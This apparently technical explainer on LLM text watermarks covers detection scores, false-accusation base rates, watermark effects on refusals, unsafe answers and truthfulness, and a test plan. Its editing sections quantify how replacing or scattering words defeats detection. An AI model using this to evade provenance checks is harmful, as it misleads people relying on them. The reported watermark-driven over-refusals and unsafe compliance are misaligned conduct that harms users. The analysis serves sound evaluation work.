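Without a second model, a detector can still make better use of predictable text by changing how it scores $r$. When the model gives a token a probability of 1%, Aaronson's rule picks it only if its $r$ is extremely high, 0.99 on average. In a text where nearly every token is near-certain, much of the evidence lies in these rare surprises. Lattimore (2026), in *Refined Detection for Gumbel Watermarking*, therefore replaced Aaronson's $-\ln(1-r)$ with a score that rises more steeply near 1:

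$$S(r) = \min\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{\varepsilon}},\ \frac{1}{\sqrt{1-r}}\right) - (2-\sqrt{\varepsilon}), \qquad \varepsilon = \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{n}$$

where $\delta$ is the chosen false positive rate and $n$ the number of tokens. Subtracting $2-\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ makes the average zero for unmarked text. The minimum puts a cap on the score, which stops one lucky token from deciding the result. Aaronson's score has no upper limit, as *Watermarkable Multi-Draft Speculative Sampling via Poisson Processes* (2026) points out, but it rises slowly enough not to need one.

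For 400 tokens and a 1% false positive rate, one token moves the two scores by the following number of standard deviations:

| $r$ | Aaronson's score | Lattimore's score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.31 | −0.35 |
| 0.9 | 1.30 | 0.93 |
| 0.99 | 3.61 | 5.41 |
| 0.999 | 5.91 | 5.41 |

Lattimore proved that this refined detector is close to the best possible one that doesn't use a language model, assuming that the generating model's token probabilities at each position are independent draws from one distribution. If every choice is between a likely token and an unlikely one, and the unlikely token's probability falls from 10% to 1%, the refined detector needs ten times as much text, ignoring logarithmic factors. The amount of text required by Aaronson's original guarantee, which depends on the square of the entropy, grows by a factor of 34.

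Real text, however, has a few wide-open choices among many forced ones, and the new score has no such advantage there. Lattimore reports only brief tests, which confirmed the benefit on artificial examples but found that the new score did slightly worse than Aaronson's on real language. Lattimore also expects an enormous improvement from even a crude second model that identifies the forced tokens, so entropy weighting is the better option to pursue for now.

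### Marked, unmarked or uncertain

Lattimore's detector returns either "watermarked" or "unknown". It never returns "unmarked", because a marked text with little entropy can look exactly like an unmarked one. Ruling out the mark would require showing that a marked version of the text would have had enough entropy to score higher.

The SynthID-Text detector that Google publishes classifies text as watermarked, not watermarked or uncertain. The provider sets two thresholds. Texts that score above the upper one are classified as watermarked, texts below the lower one as not watermarked, and the rest as uncertain. Moving the thresholds apart reduces both false positives and false negatives but leaves more texts uncertain. Dathathri and colleagues used this method to reach a 95% detection rate at a 1% false positive rate on the texts that were not classified as uncertain.

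A detection rate can mislead when it leaves out texts for which the detector gave no verdict. Suppose a detector tests 100 watermarked texts, returns "uncertain" for 40 and correctly flags 57 of the other 60. Its detection rate is 95% among the 60 texts with a verdict but 57% among all 100.

Google's Bayesian detector learns from marked and unmarked examples to estimate the probability that a text carries the mark. Sander and colleagues object that this gives no controlled false positive rate and that the estimates depend on the training examples, so they may not hold for other kinds of text. The probability also depends on what share of the training examples were marked. If half were marked and the detector gives a text a 90% probability, the evidence favours the mark by nine to one. If only one in a hundred of the texts being checked is marked, the same evidence gives a probability of about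 8%.

### How many flags are right

A university runs 10,000 essays through a detector that catches 80% of marked texts and wrongly flags 1% of unmarked ones. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, gives the same rates for OpenAI's detector on 200-token passages. How much the university can trust a flag depends on how many of the essays are marked.

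| | 10% of essays marked | 1% of essays marked |
|---|---|---|
| Marked essays flagged | 800 of 1,000 | 80 of 100 |
| Unmarked essays flagged | 90 of 9,000 | 99 of 9,900 |
| Flags that are right | 90% | 45% |
| Unflagged essays that are marked | 2.2% | 0.2% |

In both columns, the detector flags 80% of marked essays and 1% of unmarked ones. When few essays are marked, the 1% applies to a much larger group than the 80%, so most of the flagged students are innocent. Even when 90% of flags are correct, a flag alone is not enough to justify punishing anyone, since 90 students would be wrongly accused.

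A stricter threshold raises the share of flags that are correct much more than a higher detection rate does. TextSeal caught 63% of marked texts at a false positive rate of 0.1%, in a test on questions in five languages with answers averaging 150 tokens. At those rates, if 1% of 10,000 essays were marked, the university would flag about 63 marked essays and 10 unmarked ones, so 86% of flags would be correct. At a 1% false positive rate, catching every marked essay would raise that share only from 45% to 50%.

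These calculations also depend on the false positive rate being correct. If the detector mishandled repeated phrases and its true rate were 2%, only 29% of the flags in the second column would be right. Errors can also come in clusters. If an assignment asks every student to quote the same long passage, and that passage happens to fit the key, many of the essays will score too high. At a 1% false positive rate, a student who submits ten unmarked essays over a degree has a 9.6% chance of at least one false flag.

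A "yes" from a detector doesn't show how strong the evidence is, so anyone who has to act on the result needs the score too. With a 1% threshold, an essay with a p-value of one in a hundred million gets the same flag as one that just passes, although the first is almost certainly marked and the second could easily be a coincidence.

### What a positive result supports

If the score is high enough to rule out chance, the text probably passed through the provider's model, but the model didn't necessarily write it. Anthropic says that a detected mark is not fully conclusive, because people use Claude to proofread, translate, summarise or convert text that came from somewhere else. Someone may also have changed the text or combined it with other writing afterwards. The textGrain paper's first author told 樊 that a watermark is a clue for checking a text's origin and can't establish how much of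 it a person wrote and how much AI wrote.

Holland & Hart's *Claude Leaves a Mark*, a law firm's advice to other lawyers, concludes that the watermark "signals processing, not authorship". In the United States, some judges require lawyers to disclose any use of AI in preparing a filing, some require them to certify that they have checked AI-generated material, and others rely on the general duty not to file unfounded claims. If a judge requires disclosure, a mark in a filing without one is a good reason to ask questions, because processing text with AI counts as using it. The mark is almost no help in telling whether a lawyer checked the material, since the lawyer may have verified every citation.

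Holland & Hart also warns that a brief sent to Claude only for grammar may carry the same type of mark as one that Claude drafted. This is probably too pessimistic for light corrections, but asking Claude to improve the style is riskier because it might rewrite whole paragraphs. A lawyer can also produce marked text without opening Claude. The firm quotes Mauro Messias, an attorney and engineer, who points out that the legal services Harvey and Legora use Claude and that the mark comes with the model. The firm advises keeping a record of how AI was used. This is sensible for students too, because drafts and notes can show who developed an argument, which a watermark can't do.

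### What a negative result supports

A negative result means only that the detector did not find enough of one provider's mark. It is not evidence that a person wrote the text. According to Anthropic, Claude's own text can lack a detectable mark if the passage is very short, if an older model wrote it before marking began, or if someone heavily edited, paraphrased or translated it. The text may also come from another company's model. Claude's detector looks for Claude's mark, so it would give a negative result for an essay written entirely by ChatGPT.

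In the university example, a negative result lowers the chance that an essay is watermarked from 10% to 2.2%. If students know about the check and switch to a model without a watermark, the share of watermarked essays falls while the share written by AI stays the same. The university would see fewer flags and might wrongly conclude that its students had stopped using AI.

OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* describes text watermarking and detection as early technologies with significant limitations. A negative result is most informative when the tester already knows where the text came from. If a company checks an unedited 2,000-token report that a supported model generated with default settings, and the detector finds no watermark, then the report probably had very little entropy or the watermark wasn't working.

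## Checking what the watermark does to the model's behaviour

A provider also has to know whether the watermark changes the answers people get. Most tests so far have measured whether the watermark makes the text worse, and only a few have measured its effect on refusals, harmful answers and truthfulness.

### Quality as users see it

In the largest quality test, Dathathri and colleagues at Google served watermarked responses to part of Gemini's traffic and compared their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings with those for unmarked responses. Across nearly 20 million responses, they found no statistically significant difference. People who compared marked and unmarked answers side by side saw no difference in quality either, and scores on standard benchmarks did not change.

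This is good evidence that ordinary users don't notice the mark, but ratings are a poor way to find rare harms. Suppose half of the 20 million responses carried the mark, and it caused one extra dangerous answer per 100,000 responses, or 100 in total. If one user in a hundred leaves a rating, only about one of those 100 answers would be rated, and the rating might well be a thumbs-up from a user who wanted the dangerous answer.

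Anthropic tells customers that Claude's watermark "doesn't change the meaning, quality, or readability" of a response. Daring Fireball's *Anthropic’s ‘Watermark’ Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing* (2026) holds the company to that claim and calls it unacceptable for a tool to give up "an iota of clarity" for a hidden mark. No experiment can prove that a watermark meets that standard, because a test can only show that any change is too small for it to detect.

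### Lost points on tasks

Tasks with right answers give a sharper measure than ratings. In *Downstream Trade-offs of a Family of Text Watermarks*, Ajith, Singh and Pruthi (2023) tested three green-list watermarks on LLaMA, Mistral and OPT models with about 7 billion parameters. They set each watermark just strong enough for its detector to catch 75% of 50-token texts at a 1% false positive rate, then measured how much of its advantage over guessing each model lost. For example, a model whose accuracy on yes/no questions falls from 80% to 75% loses 5 of its 30 points above chance, or 17%.

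| Kind of task | Typical loss |
|---|---|
| Classification with fixed labels | 10–20% |
| Multiple choice | About 7% |
| Short answers | 10–15% |
| Translation | 5–15% |

Classification suffered most because of how the researchers wrote the prompts. Every prompt ended the same way, for example with "Answer:", so the hash produced the same green list where the model had to write its label. If "yes" is green there and "no" is red, the watermark pushes the model towards "yes" on every question. On one set of yes/no questions, this reduced OPT to guessing with 19% of keys. OPT's green list held a quarter of the vocabulary, and 19% is the chance that one particular label is green and the other red (0.25 × 0.75). Multiple-choice options were much longer, 17 or 34 words on average, so each contained a mixture of green and red tokens and the effect mostly cancelled out.

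These figures are now mainly of historical interest, because the models are old and the providers whose methods are public do not use green lists. Ajith and colleagues also found slightly smaller losses in stronger models. In the 2026 mathematics test by Sander and colleagues, SynthID-Text did not lower the score, while Aaronson's rule lowered it by eight percentage points. But the problem with the fixed prompt ending does not depend on the age of the model, and it may explain more worrying results on safety.

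### Refusals, unsafe answers and truthfulness

Verma and colleagues asked whether watermarks undo some of a model's alignment training. They tested four small chat models, Phi-3-Mini, Mistral-7B, Qwen2-7B and LLaMA-3.1-8B, with two watermarks: a green list with γ = 0.25 and δ = 2, and Aaronson's rule. They generated responses at temperature 1, and used three sets of prompts:

- For truthfulness, they used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. GPT-4o-Mini scored each answer from 0 to 5 against lists of correct and incorrect answers.
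- For safety, they used 3,819 harmful prompts from five published collections. A language model judged whether each response was unsafe, following instructions taken from Meta's LLaMA-Guard classifier.
- For over-refusal, they used 680 harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as "How to kill a Python process." Every refusal here is a mistake.

Truthfulness fell in all four models with both watermarks, and fell further with the green list. The other two measures depended on the model:

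| Model | Refusals of harmless prompts, green list | Refusals of harmless prompts, Aaronson's rule | Unsafe answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | +14.2% | +43.5% | Fewer |
| Qwen2-7B | −7.0% | −9.1% | +1.2% (green list), +3.9% (Aaronson's rule) |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B | Almost no change | Almost no change | More |

Watermarking made Phi-3-Mini refuse more requests of all kinds, so it also gave fewer unsafe answers. Verma and colleagues insist on reporting unsafe answers and refusals together because the first measure alone would suggest that the model had become safer.

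The number of extra refusals depends heavily on whether the percentages are relative changes or percentage points. Without a watermark, Phi-3-Mini refused roughly 100 of the 680 harmless prompts. If the changes are relative, the green list added about 14 refusals and Aaronson's rule about 44. If they are percentage points, the increases are about 97 and 296, respectively. Fourteen extra refusals could easily be chance, since two unmarked runs could differ by that much. The other three increases are too large to be chance, provided that each prompt is an independent trial.

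Watermarking also changed the behaviour of larger models. With the green list, Qwen2.5-14B became more cautious, while Mistral-Small-24B and Gemma-27B gave more unsafe answers with both watermarks. Truthfulness fell considerably in Mistral-Small-24B but hardly at all in the other two. Within the Qwen2.5 family, larger models gave fewer unsafe answers with the green list and more with Aaronson's rule. These results show no obvious pattern, and Verma and colleagues say that nobody can predict the direction of the change in advance.

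The loss in reward shrank as the temperature fell and was appreciable only above about 0.6. Typical deployments reportedly use a temperature of about 0.7, so tests at temperature 1 probably overstate the effect for many services.

### Does the split between green and red explain it?

Verma and colleagues' explanation is that the hash ignores meaning. It may put "dangerous" or "authorities" on the red list and "ingredients" or "detonate" on the green list, and the boost then favours an unsafe continuation. This can happen in a single response, but it can't by itself explain why one model becomes more cautious and another less cautious.

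To explain this, they suggest that the tokens that matter for alignment may be red more often in models with strong safety training, such as Phi-3-Mini. But the hash doesn't depend on a model's training, so over all keys every token has the same 25% chance of being green. And if Phi-3-Mini's refusal words were red more often, it should refuse less, not more.

The arithmetic of the green list gives a different prediction. Suppose a reply can open in only two ways, with a word that leads to a refusal or a word that leads to an answer. With γ = 0.25 and δ = 2, the chance of a refusal becomes:

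| Chance of refusal without the mark | Only the refusal word is green | Only the answer word is green | Average over all keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 98.5% | 54.9% | 85.0% |
| 50% | 88.1% | 11.9% | 50.0% |
| 10% | 45.1% | 1.5% | 15.0% |

Nothing changes when both words have the same colour, which happens with 62.5% of keys. On average, a green list makes the model answer more of the harmful prompts it would usually refuse, and refuse more of the harmless prompts it would usually answer.

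Phi-3-Mini, by contrast, refused more often on both sets of prompts, and Qwen2-7B refused less often on both. A single watermark key can make a model more or less likely to refuse in general, which would produce this pattern.

### One key for every prompt

Chat software puts fixed markers between the user's message and the model's reply, so the last few tokens before a reply are often the same whatever the user asked. If the context width is no longer than this run of markers, the first token of every reply gets the same green list, just as every label did after "Answer:" in Ajith and colleagues' tests. The opening of a reply also strongly affects whether the model refuses. A key that happens to favour "Sorry" over "Sure" at that position would make the model more cautious on every prompt.

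With Aaronson's rule the effect is more abrupt, because the keyed numbers leave nothing to chance. Suppose the refusal word has $r = 0.9$ and the answer word has $r = 0.4$, and the unmarked model refuses with probability $p$. The refusal word wins when

$$\frac{-\ln 0.9}{p} < \frac{-\ln 0.4}{1-p}$$

which is true whenever $p$ is above 10.3%. With this key, the model refuses every prompt that it would have refused more than 10.3% of the time, and answers all the others. If the two numbers were swapped, the cut-off would be 89.7%. Over all keys the cut-off is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100%, so a prompt with a 30% chance of refusal still gets a refusal from 30% of keys. That is all that "distortion-free" promises here. But a provider using one key has one cut-off for everybody.

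This can make the results of a safety test unreliable. Suppose half of the 680 harmless prompts each have a 30% chance of refusal and the other half have none. An unmarked model would refuse about 102 of them, give or take 8. With Aaronson's rule, 30% of keys would produce 340 refusals and 70% would produce none, though the average over keys would still be 102. Real prompts vary more, and a reply can switch between refusing and complying after its first word, so the real swings should be smaller. Still, a rise of 43.5% with one key would not be surprising, and testing more prompts with the same key would not show whether it was due to chance.

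SynthID-Text has a milder form of the same weakness. A 30-layer tournament leaves little randomness in a choice between two words, and repeated context masking within a response does not affect a context that recurs at the start of every response.

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024) proved in *Distortion-free Watermarks are not Truly Distortion-free under Watermark Key Collisions* that no watermark can keep responses independent when they share the same keyed numbers. Let $P_k(x)$ be the probability of token $x$ once the keyed numbers $k$ are known, and $p(x)$ its original probability. If two responses use the same keyed numbers, both contain $x$ with probability $P_k(x)^2$. For the two responses to look independent, the average of $P_k(x)^2$ over keys must equal $p(x)^2$. Since the average of $P_k(x)$ is already $p(x)$, its variance must be zero, so the key never changes the probability of any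 token and there is no watermark. Wu and colleagues also propose an adjustable watermark, in which reducing the dependence on the key weakens the mark. A fresh key for every response would avoid the problem, but the detector would then have to test every key, which would produce too many false alarms.

The detector skips the first few tokens of a reply, so it seems they could be sampled with ordinary random numbers without weakening detection. This would remove the watermark key's influence on token choice where it matters most for refusals.

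### What the fixed key leaves unexplained

A fixed key is a plausible cause of the changes in refusals, but it fits the truthfulness results less well. With a distortion-free mark, a randomly chosen key should improve truthfulness about as often as it harms it, but Verma and colleagues saw truthfulness fall in all four models with Aaronson's rule. This could be luck, since four independent results would all be falls one time in 16. Another possible explanation is that Aaronson's rule can cause repetition loops, which a judge would mark down whatever the key.

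Verma and colleagues also argue that the harm goes beyond fluency. When they generated several watermarked responses and chose the one with the lowest perplexity, reward did not recover at all with the green list and barely recovered with Aaronson's rule. This shows that perplexity is a poor guide to safety and truthfulness, but not how the watermark caused the change.

Repeating the experiment with many keys would distinguish between these explanations. If the fixed key is responsible, Phi-3-Mini should become more cautious with some keys and less with others, and with Aaronson's rule the average should return to the unmarked level. With a green list, the average should show the pull towards the middle. If the model becomes more cautious with nearly all keys, something else is wrong, perhaps in the software. Verma and colleagues do not report how the results vary between keys. Until somebody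 measures this, their figures are best read as evidence that a watermark can change a model's refusals, not as estimates of how much it usually does.

Individual examples are even weaker evidence. Verma and colleagues print pairs of responses in which LLaMA-8B refuses a request without the watermark and complies with it, for instance by explaining how to get a credit card in a dog's name. But a model can also refuse a prompt on one run and answer it on another with no watermark. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave 876 harmful prompts to four open models and repeated each one with five random seeds, the starting numbers for the sampling software. At temperature 1, between 12.6% and 23.6% of prompts got different verdicts (refused, partly answered or answered) depending only on the seed. Some of this variation came from the judge, since 5% to 12% of the verdicts changed even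 with greedy decoding, when the responses should have been practically identical.

### What Anthropic has reported

Anthropic says that its internal tests found no effect on the content, creativity or readability of Claude's writing. It gives no figures and doesn't mention refusals, unsafe answers or truthfulness. A change in refusals would presumably count as a change in content, but a test of writing quality might not include prompts that Claude is likely to refuse.

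This does not contradict Verma and colleagues, because Claude uses a version of SynthID-Text, which they did not test, and is far more capable than their models. If a model refuses a harmful prompt 99.99% of the time, a watermark can hardly change whether it refuses. The risk lies in borderline requests, where the model is about as likely to help as to refuse. Anthropic's account of the method does not cover these well, because it describes the choices that the watermark uses as low-stakes, and whether to help with a borderline request is not a low-stakes choice.

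Google's tests also do not count refusals. They show that watermarked responses are on average as good as unwatermarked ones, as one would expect from a distortion-free watermark. A provider that wants to reassure its customers about safety would need to publish refusal and unsafe-answer rates with and without the watermark.

### Choosing among marked responses

Verma and colleagues' remedy, Alignment Resampling, is best-of-n applied to a watermarked model. If the mark lowers the average reward by ε, and rewards are normally distributed with a standard deviation of σ, then

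$$E[\text{best of } n \text{ marked}] - E[\text{one unmarked}] \;\geq\; C\sqrt{\ln n} - \varepsilon, \qquad C = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{\pi \ln 2}} \approx 0.68\,\sigma$$

The first term is the gain from selection and the second is the loss from the watermark. For n = 2, the first term is 0.56σ, so two candidates offset any loss smaller than that. For n = 4, the bound gives 0.80σ, although the true gain is 1.03σ. The gap widens as n grows. At n = 64, the bound gives 1.38σ and the true gain is 2.34σ. Verma and colleagues mistakenly call the bound tight for large n, but the error is conservative because the bound understates the gain.

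The method works directly with a green list, because the draw after the boost is still random. Aaronson's rule picks the token with the smallest $Z_i = -\ln(r_i)/p_i$, so with one key all n candidates would be identical. Verma and colleagues therefore loosen the rule by drawing a token at random, with probabilities proportional to $1/Z_i$. In the earlier example with "grey", "overcast" and "damp", the original rule always picks "overcast", while the loosened one picks it 72% of the time and each of the others about 14%.

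The looser rule makes the candidates differ, but the watermark is no longer distortion-free. In a choice between two tokens with probabilities of 90% and 10%, the likelier token's probability falls to 81.6% when averaged over keys. If it starts at 99%, it falls to 96.3%, so the unlikely token appears 37 times in a thousand choices instead of 10. With a green list with γ = 0.5 and δ = 2, it would appear 23 times. If a model would refuse a harmful request 90% of the time, the looser rule roughly doubles its chance of complying before the reward model scores any candidates.

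One better way to get varied candidates would be to give each of four candidates its own key, which leaves every probability unchanged on average. The detector would then have to test four keys, each at a false positive rate of 0.25%, to keep the overall rate at 1%. Separate keys also give the candidates different cut-offs for refusing, so the reward model can reject a bad opening that one key happens to force.

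In the experiments, four candidates were enough for truthfulness to match or exceed that of a single unmarked response in all four main models, and two candidates already brought most of the gain. Unsafe answers and over-refusals also fell, often below the unmarked level. The three larger models recovered in the same way. A second reward model gave similar results, except that Phi-3-Mini still refused slightly more harmless prompts with the green list.

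Selection also left the watermark almost intact. The table shows the F1 score, which combines the share of watermarked texts the detector catches with the share of its flags that are correct. A perfect detector scores 1.

| Model | Watermark | One response | Best of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-8B | Green list | 0.937 | 0.937 |
| LLaMA-8B | Aaronson's rule | 0.959 | 0.955 |
| Phi-3-Mini | Green list | 0.896 | 0.904 |
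| Phi-3-Mini | Aaronson's rule | 0.941 | 0.939 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Green list | 0.937 | 0.929 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Aaronson's rule | 0.976 | 0.976 |

This result is expected, because every candidate carries the mark and the reward model, which has no access to the key, cannot directly select for weakly marked responses. It could still weaken the mark indirectly by favouring shorter or more predictable answers. The detectors in this test also wrongly flagged between 4.4% and 10.1% of unmarked texts, a much higher rate than a provider could accept in practice. A small loss of signal might show up more clearly at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

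### The right baseline

Verma and colleagues compare the best of several marked responses with a single unmarked one. Best-of-n improves an unmarked model too, so this comparison mixes the harm from the watermark with the benefit of the reward model. Suppose the watermark costs 0.3 standard deviations of reward (an invented figure) and leaves the spread unchanged:

| | One response | Best of 4 |
|---|---|---|
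| Unmarked | 0 | +1.03 |
| Marked | −0.30 | +0.73 |

When both models use best-of-4, the marked model scores 0.30 below the unmarked one, the same gap as without selection. Selection raises both scores by the same amount, so it does not reduce the loss from watermarking. The marked model with best-of-4 does beat a single unmarked response by 0.73, but this looks like a full recovery only because the unmarked model is denied selection.

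The right comparison depends on the decision. If a provider must add a watermark and wants its users to be no worse off than before, a single unmarked response is a reasonable baseline, though generating the extra candidates takes more compute. If the provider already uses best-of-n, or has the compute to do so, the watermark's effect is the gap between best-of-n with and without it. For rare harmful answers, this gap may be too small to matter. With a reward model that always identifies a harmful answer, best-of-4 reduces a harmful rate of 1% to one in a hundred million and a rate of 1.5% to about five in a hundred million.

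### A test plan

A provider can settle most of these questions before launch with the model, settings and safeguards it intends to use:

1. Collect harmful prompts, harmless prompts that sound dangerous, and factual questions. Include plenty of borderline cases, because clear-cut ones rarely change. In Larsen's tests, 89% of requests involving copyright got unstable verdicts, compared with none of the requests about self-harm.
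2. Run every prompt without the watermark, using 20 random seeds. The differences between these runs show how much the results vary by chance.
3. Run the same prompts with the watermark, using 20 keys. Repeating a prompt with one key is no substitute, since Aaronson's rule would simply return the same answer.
4. For each run, count unsafe answers to harmful prompts and refusals of harmless ones separately, and score truthfulness on the factual questions. Use the same judge throughout and don't tell it which responses carry the mark. Larsen's two judges disagreed on 11% of responses, so people should check a sample.
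5. If the service uses best-of-n, apply it with the same n and the same reward model to both the marked and the unmarked runs.

With Verma and colleagues' 4,499 safety and over-refusal prompts, this comes to about 180,000 responses before any best-of-n sampling, which is very few for a large service.

The average over keys shows whether the watermark changes the model's behaviour in general, and the spread between keys shows how much the effect depends on the key. Suppose over-refusal averages 15% with and without the watermark, but varies by 1 percentage point between unmarked runs and by 5 points between keys. The watermark then doesn't make the model more cautious on average, but a provider that picks one key at random could easily end up with a rate of 10% or 20%. To reduce that risk, the provider can leave the opening tokens unmarked, rotate among several keys, or test the keys and reject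 the bad ones. If the average itself has moved, changing keys won't help, and the provider needs a weaker mark or a different method. Testing twenty keys with a spread of 5 points estimates the average to within about 1.1 points, which is enough to detect a shift of 3 points but not 1.

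## Testing whether the mark survives editing

People often swap words in a model's response, cut sentences or paste a few paragraphs into a document of their own. Before running any tests, a provider can estimate how much each of these changes weakens the mark.

### What a changed word costs

Because the detector recomputes the keyed values from the preceding tokens, a position keeps its signal only if its own token and every token in its context are intact. If someone replaces a random share ε of the tokens and the context width is $h$, the share of positions that keep their signal is

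$$(1-\varepsilon)^{h+1}$$

The remaining positions score like unmarked text. The earlier 200-token example had 130 green tokens, 30 more than expected by chance, which gave a z of 4.24. Suppose an editor replaces a quarter of its tokens. At a context width of zero, 75% of the excess survives and z falls to 3.2. At a width of one, 0.75², or 56%, survives and z falls to 2.4. At a width of four, only 0.75⁵, or 24%, survives and z falls to 1.0, which about one in six unmarked texts would exceed.

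Insertions and deletions do slightly less damage. Deleting a token removes its signal and breaks the context of the next $h$ tokens, but it also shortens the text, which reduces the noise. Inserting a token breaks the same contexts and adds noise, but keeps all the original tokens. The table gives the expected z after 50 random edits to the 200-token text.

| Edit | Width 0 | Width 1 | Width 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
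| None | 4.24 | 4.24 | 4.24 |
| 50 tokens replaced | 3.18 | 2.39 | 1.01 |
| 50 tokens deleted | 3.67 | 2.76 | 1.16 |
| 50 tokens inserted | 3.79 | 2.85 | 1.20 |

A 1% false positive rate corresponds to a threshold of about z = 2.33. At width 0, the average text in this example stays above that threshold until an editor has replaced 45% of its tokens. The figure is 26% at width 1 and 11% at width 4.

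The formula assumes that edits fall at random, but their placement matters a great deal when the context is wide. With a context width of four, replacing one block of 50 consecutive tokens removes the mark only from the block and the four tokens after it, and z is 3.1. If the same 50 replacements fall on every fourth token instead, every run of five tokens contains a change, and none of the mark survives. Real editing probably falls in between, since people tend to rework some sentences and leave others alone.

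By this arithmetic, a provider should choose the narrowest context it can, as Zhao and colleagues did with Unigram, which has a width of zero. But Dao, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Are AI Watermarks Valid?* that textGrain and SynthID-Text both use the four preceding tokens. One reason to accept the fragility of a wider context is that it lowers the risk of an unlucky key, which flags too much unmarked text. Dao and colleagues tested 1,000 keys per watermark at a threshold meant to flag 1% of unmarked text. With green lists and Aaronson's rule at a width of one, around 10% of keys flagged more than 1.5% of ordinary web text. Widening the context to four tokens eliminated these bad keys on web text, but not entirely on computer code, which is more repetitive. A provider that narrows the context to help the mark survive editing therefore increases the risk of accusing people who never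 used its model.

### Making up the loss with longer text

Since z grows with the square root of the length, a text that keeps a share $s$ of its signal needs $1/s^2$ times as many tokens to reach the same z. If a quarter of the tokens are replaced, the text must be 1.8 times as long at width 0, 3.2 times at width 1 and 17.8 times at width 4. At width 4, the edited text would need about 3,600 tokens to provide as much evidence as 200 unedited tokens.

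Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee arrive at the same square law for textGrain. In their model, each position keeps the watermark with a fixed probability and otherwise gets a random score. The information in a position is proportional to the square of that probability. They then ask whether a better detector could recover some of the lost information.

OpenAI's proposed detector for textGrain adds up one score per token. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee proved that in textGrain's default configuration, when the sum can't detect heavily edited text of any length, no other detector based on token scores can either. But when a fixed share of the text survives, the sum's miss rate falls more slowly with length than the best achievable rate. They propose counting the tokens whose individual p-values fall below each of a series of cut-offs, such as 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, and checking whether any count is too high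 to attribute to chance. The test corrects for the number of cut-offs and doesn't require an estimate of how much of the text has changed. Its proven advantage is that misses fall faster as texts get longer, so the gain may be small for a passage of 200 tokens.

### Cropping and mixing

Cropping is the mildest edit. With a context width of four, an excerpt of 150 consecutive tokens from the 200-token text has z = 3.6, because only its first four tokens lack their context. Deleting 50 tokens at random, as in the table, also leaves 150 tokens but lowers z to 1.16. Shuffling sentences is nearly as harmless as cropping. If the text consists of ten 20-token sentences, rearranging them removes the signal from the first four tokens of each, so 80% of the signal survives and z is 3.4.

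Mixing marked text with human writing leaves the signal intact but adds noise. If someone pastes the 200 marked tokens into a 1,000-token document, the excess is still 30 green tokens. The standard deviation, however, rises from 7.1 to 15.8, so z falls to 1.9. In general, if $m$ of a document's $N$ tokens are marked, the document's z is

$$z_{\text{document}} = z_{\text{passage}}\sqrt{\frac{m}{N}}$$

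At a 1% threshold, a detector that scores the whole document would catch the pasted passage about a third of the time. If the editor also replaces a quarter of the pasted tokens, z falls further, to 1.1 at a width of one and 0.45 at a width of four.

### Searching a document passage by passage

The detector can avoid the extra noise by scoring parts of the document separately, as TextSeal's detector does. Suppose the detector cuts the 1,000 tokens into five passages of 200. If the marked text fills one passage exactly, that passage gets the full z of 4.24.

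Each of the five tests has to be stricter, as when a detector tries several keys. The simplest adjustment, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted false positive rate by the number of tests. For an overall rate of 1%, each passage is tested at 0.2%, which raises the threshold from z = 2.33 to 2.88. A z of 4.24 is still well above that.

Marked text rarely starts where a passage does, though. If it straddles two passages equally, each contains 100 marked tokens and gets z = 2.1, and the detector will probably miss both. Overlapping passages reduce this problem at the cost of more tests:

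| Passages of 200 tokens start every… | Number of tests | Threshold for each | Expected z, worst alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 tokens | 5 | 2.88 | 2.12 |
| 100 tokens | 9 | 3.06 | 3.18 |
| 1 token | 801 | 4.22 | 4.24 |

Starting a 200-token passage every 100 tokens works much better than cutting the document into separate pieces. Starting one at every token seems to bring no further gain, partly because the correction for multiple tests counts each passage as a separate chance of a false alarm, even when two passages share 199 of their 200 tokens. A provider can find a less strict threshold by running the whole search many times on random scores and recording the highest passage score each time.

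Searching doesn't help if someone scatters the marked tokens, as Sander and colleagues found with TextSeal. If the 200 tokens are in five fragments of 40, each fragment has the same z-score as the whole document, 1.9, before any loss of context. Searching for 40-token passages takes at least 25 tests, which puts the threshold at 3.35.

### OpenAI's figures for textGrain

OpenAI published detection rates when it announced textGrain in October 2026. Rijo reports that, at a target false positive rate of 1%, the detector found the mark in about 80% of 200-token passages on psychology (roughly 150 English words) and about 95% of 400-token ones (roughly 300 words). Rates were "substantially lower" for mathematics. When a quarter of the words changed, detection fell to 17%.

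The arithmetic above predicts a drop of about this size. If scores are normally distributed, catching 80% of marked passages at a 1% threshold requires an average score 3.17 standard deviations above that of unmarked text. If OpenAI edited 200-token passages like those, replacing a quarter of the tokens at random should have the following effect.

| Context width | Signal that survives | Predicted detection rate |
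|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 52% |
| 1 | 56% | 29% |
| 4 | 24% | 6% |

textGrain has a context width of four, so 17% is better than predicted. Part of the difference comes from counting words instead of tokens. At four tokens to three words, five consecutive tokens touch only about four words on average, and a quarter of the words can change with about 33% of positions intact. The prediction then rises to 10%.

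Passages also differ in how strongly they carry the mark. Doubling the length to 400 tokens raised detection from 80% to about 95%, but it should have reached 98% if all passages were marked equally strongly. Allowing for enough variation to explain the lower figure raises the prediction for edited text to about 12%. Longer passages or edits that fell close together could account for the rest.

A stronger watermark would not survive editing much better, because the number of preceding tokens it hashes matters more here than its strength. Mistral's *Keyrings and TextOrca*, from December 2026, reports that Mistral's own watermark catches 91–95% of 256-token responses at a false positive rate of 0.1%, more than textGrain or SynthID-Text in the same comparison. OpenAI says that textGrain matched or exceeded the other approaches it tested, including SynthID-Text. Suppose a watermark hashes four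 preceding tokens and catches 93% of unedited responses at a false positive rate of 0.1%. After an editor replaces a quarter of the tokens at random, it would catch about 11%, even at a more lenient rate of 1%.

A provider testing its own watermark should publish the passage length, the subject, the false positive rate and how it made the edits, because a figure such as 17% depends on all four. It should also test passages edited by people. Random substitution is easy to automate, but it scatters the changes, which overstates how much ordinary revision damages a watermark that uses a wide context.

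### Matching the text to a secret sequence

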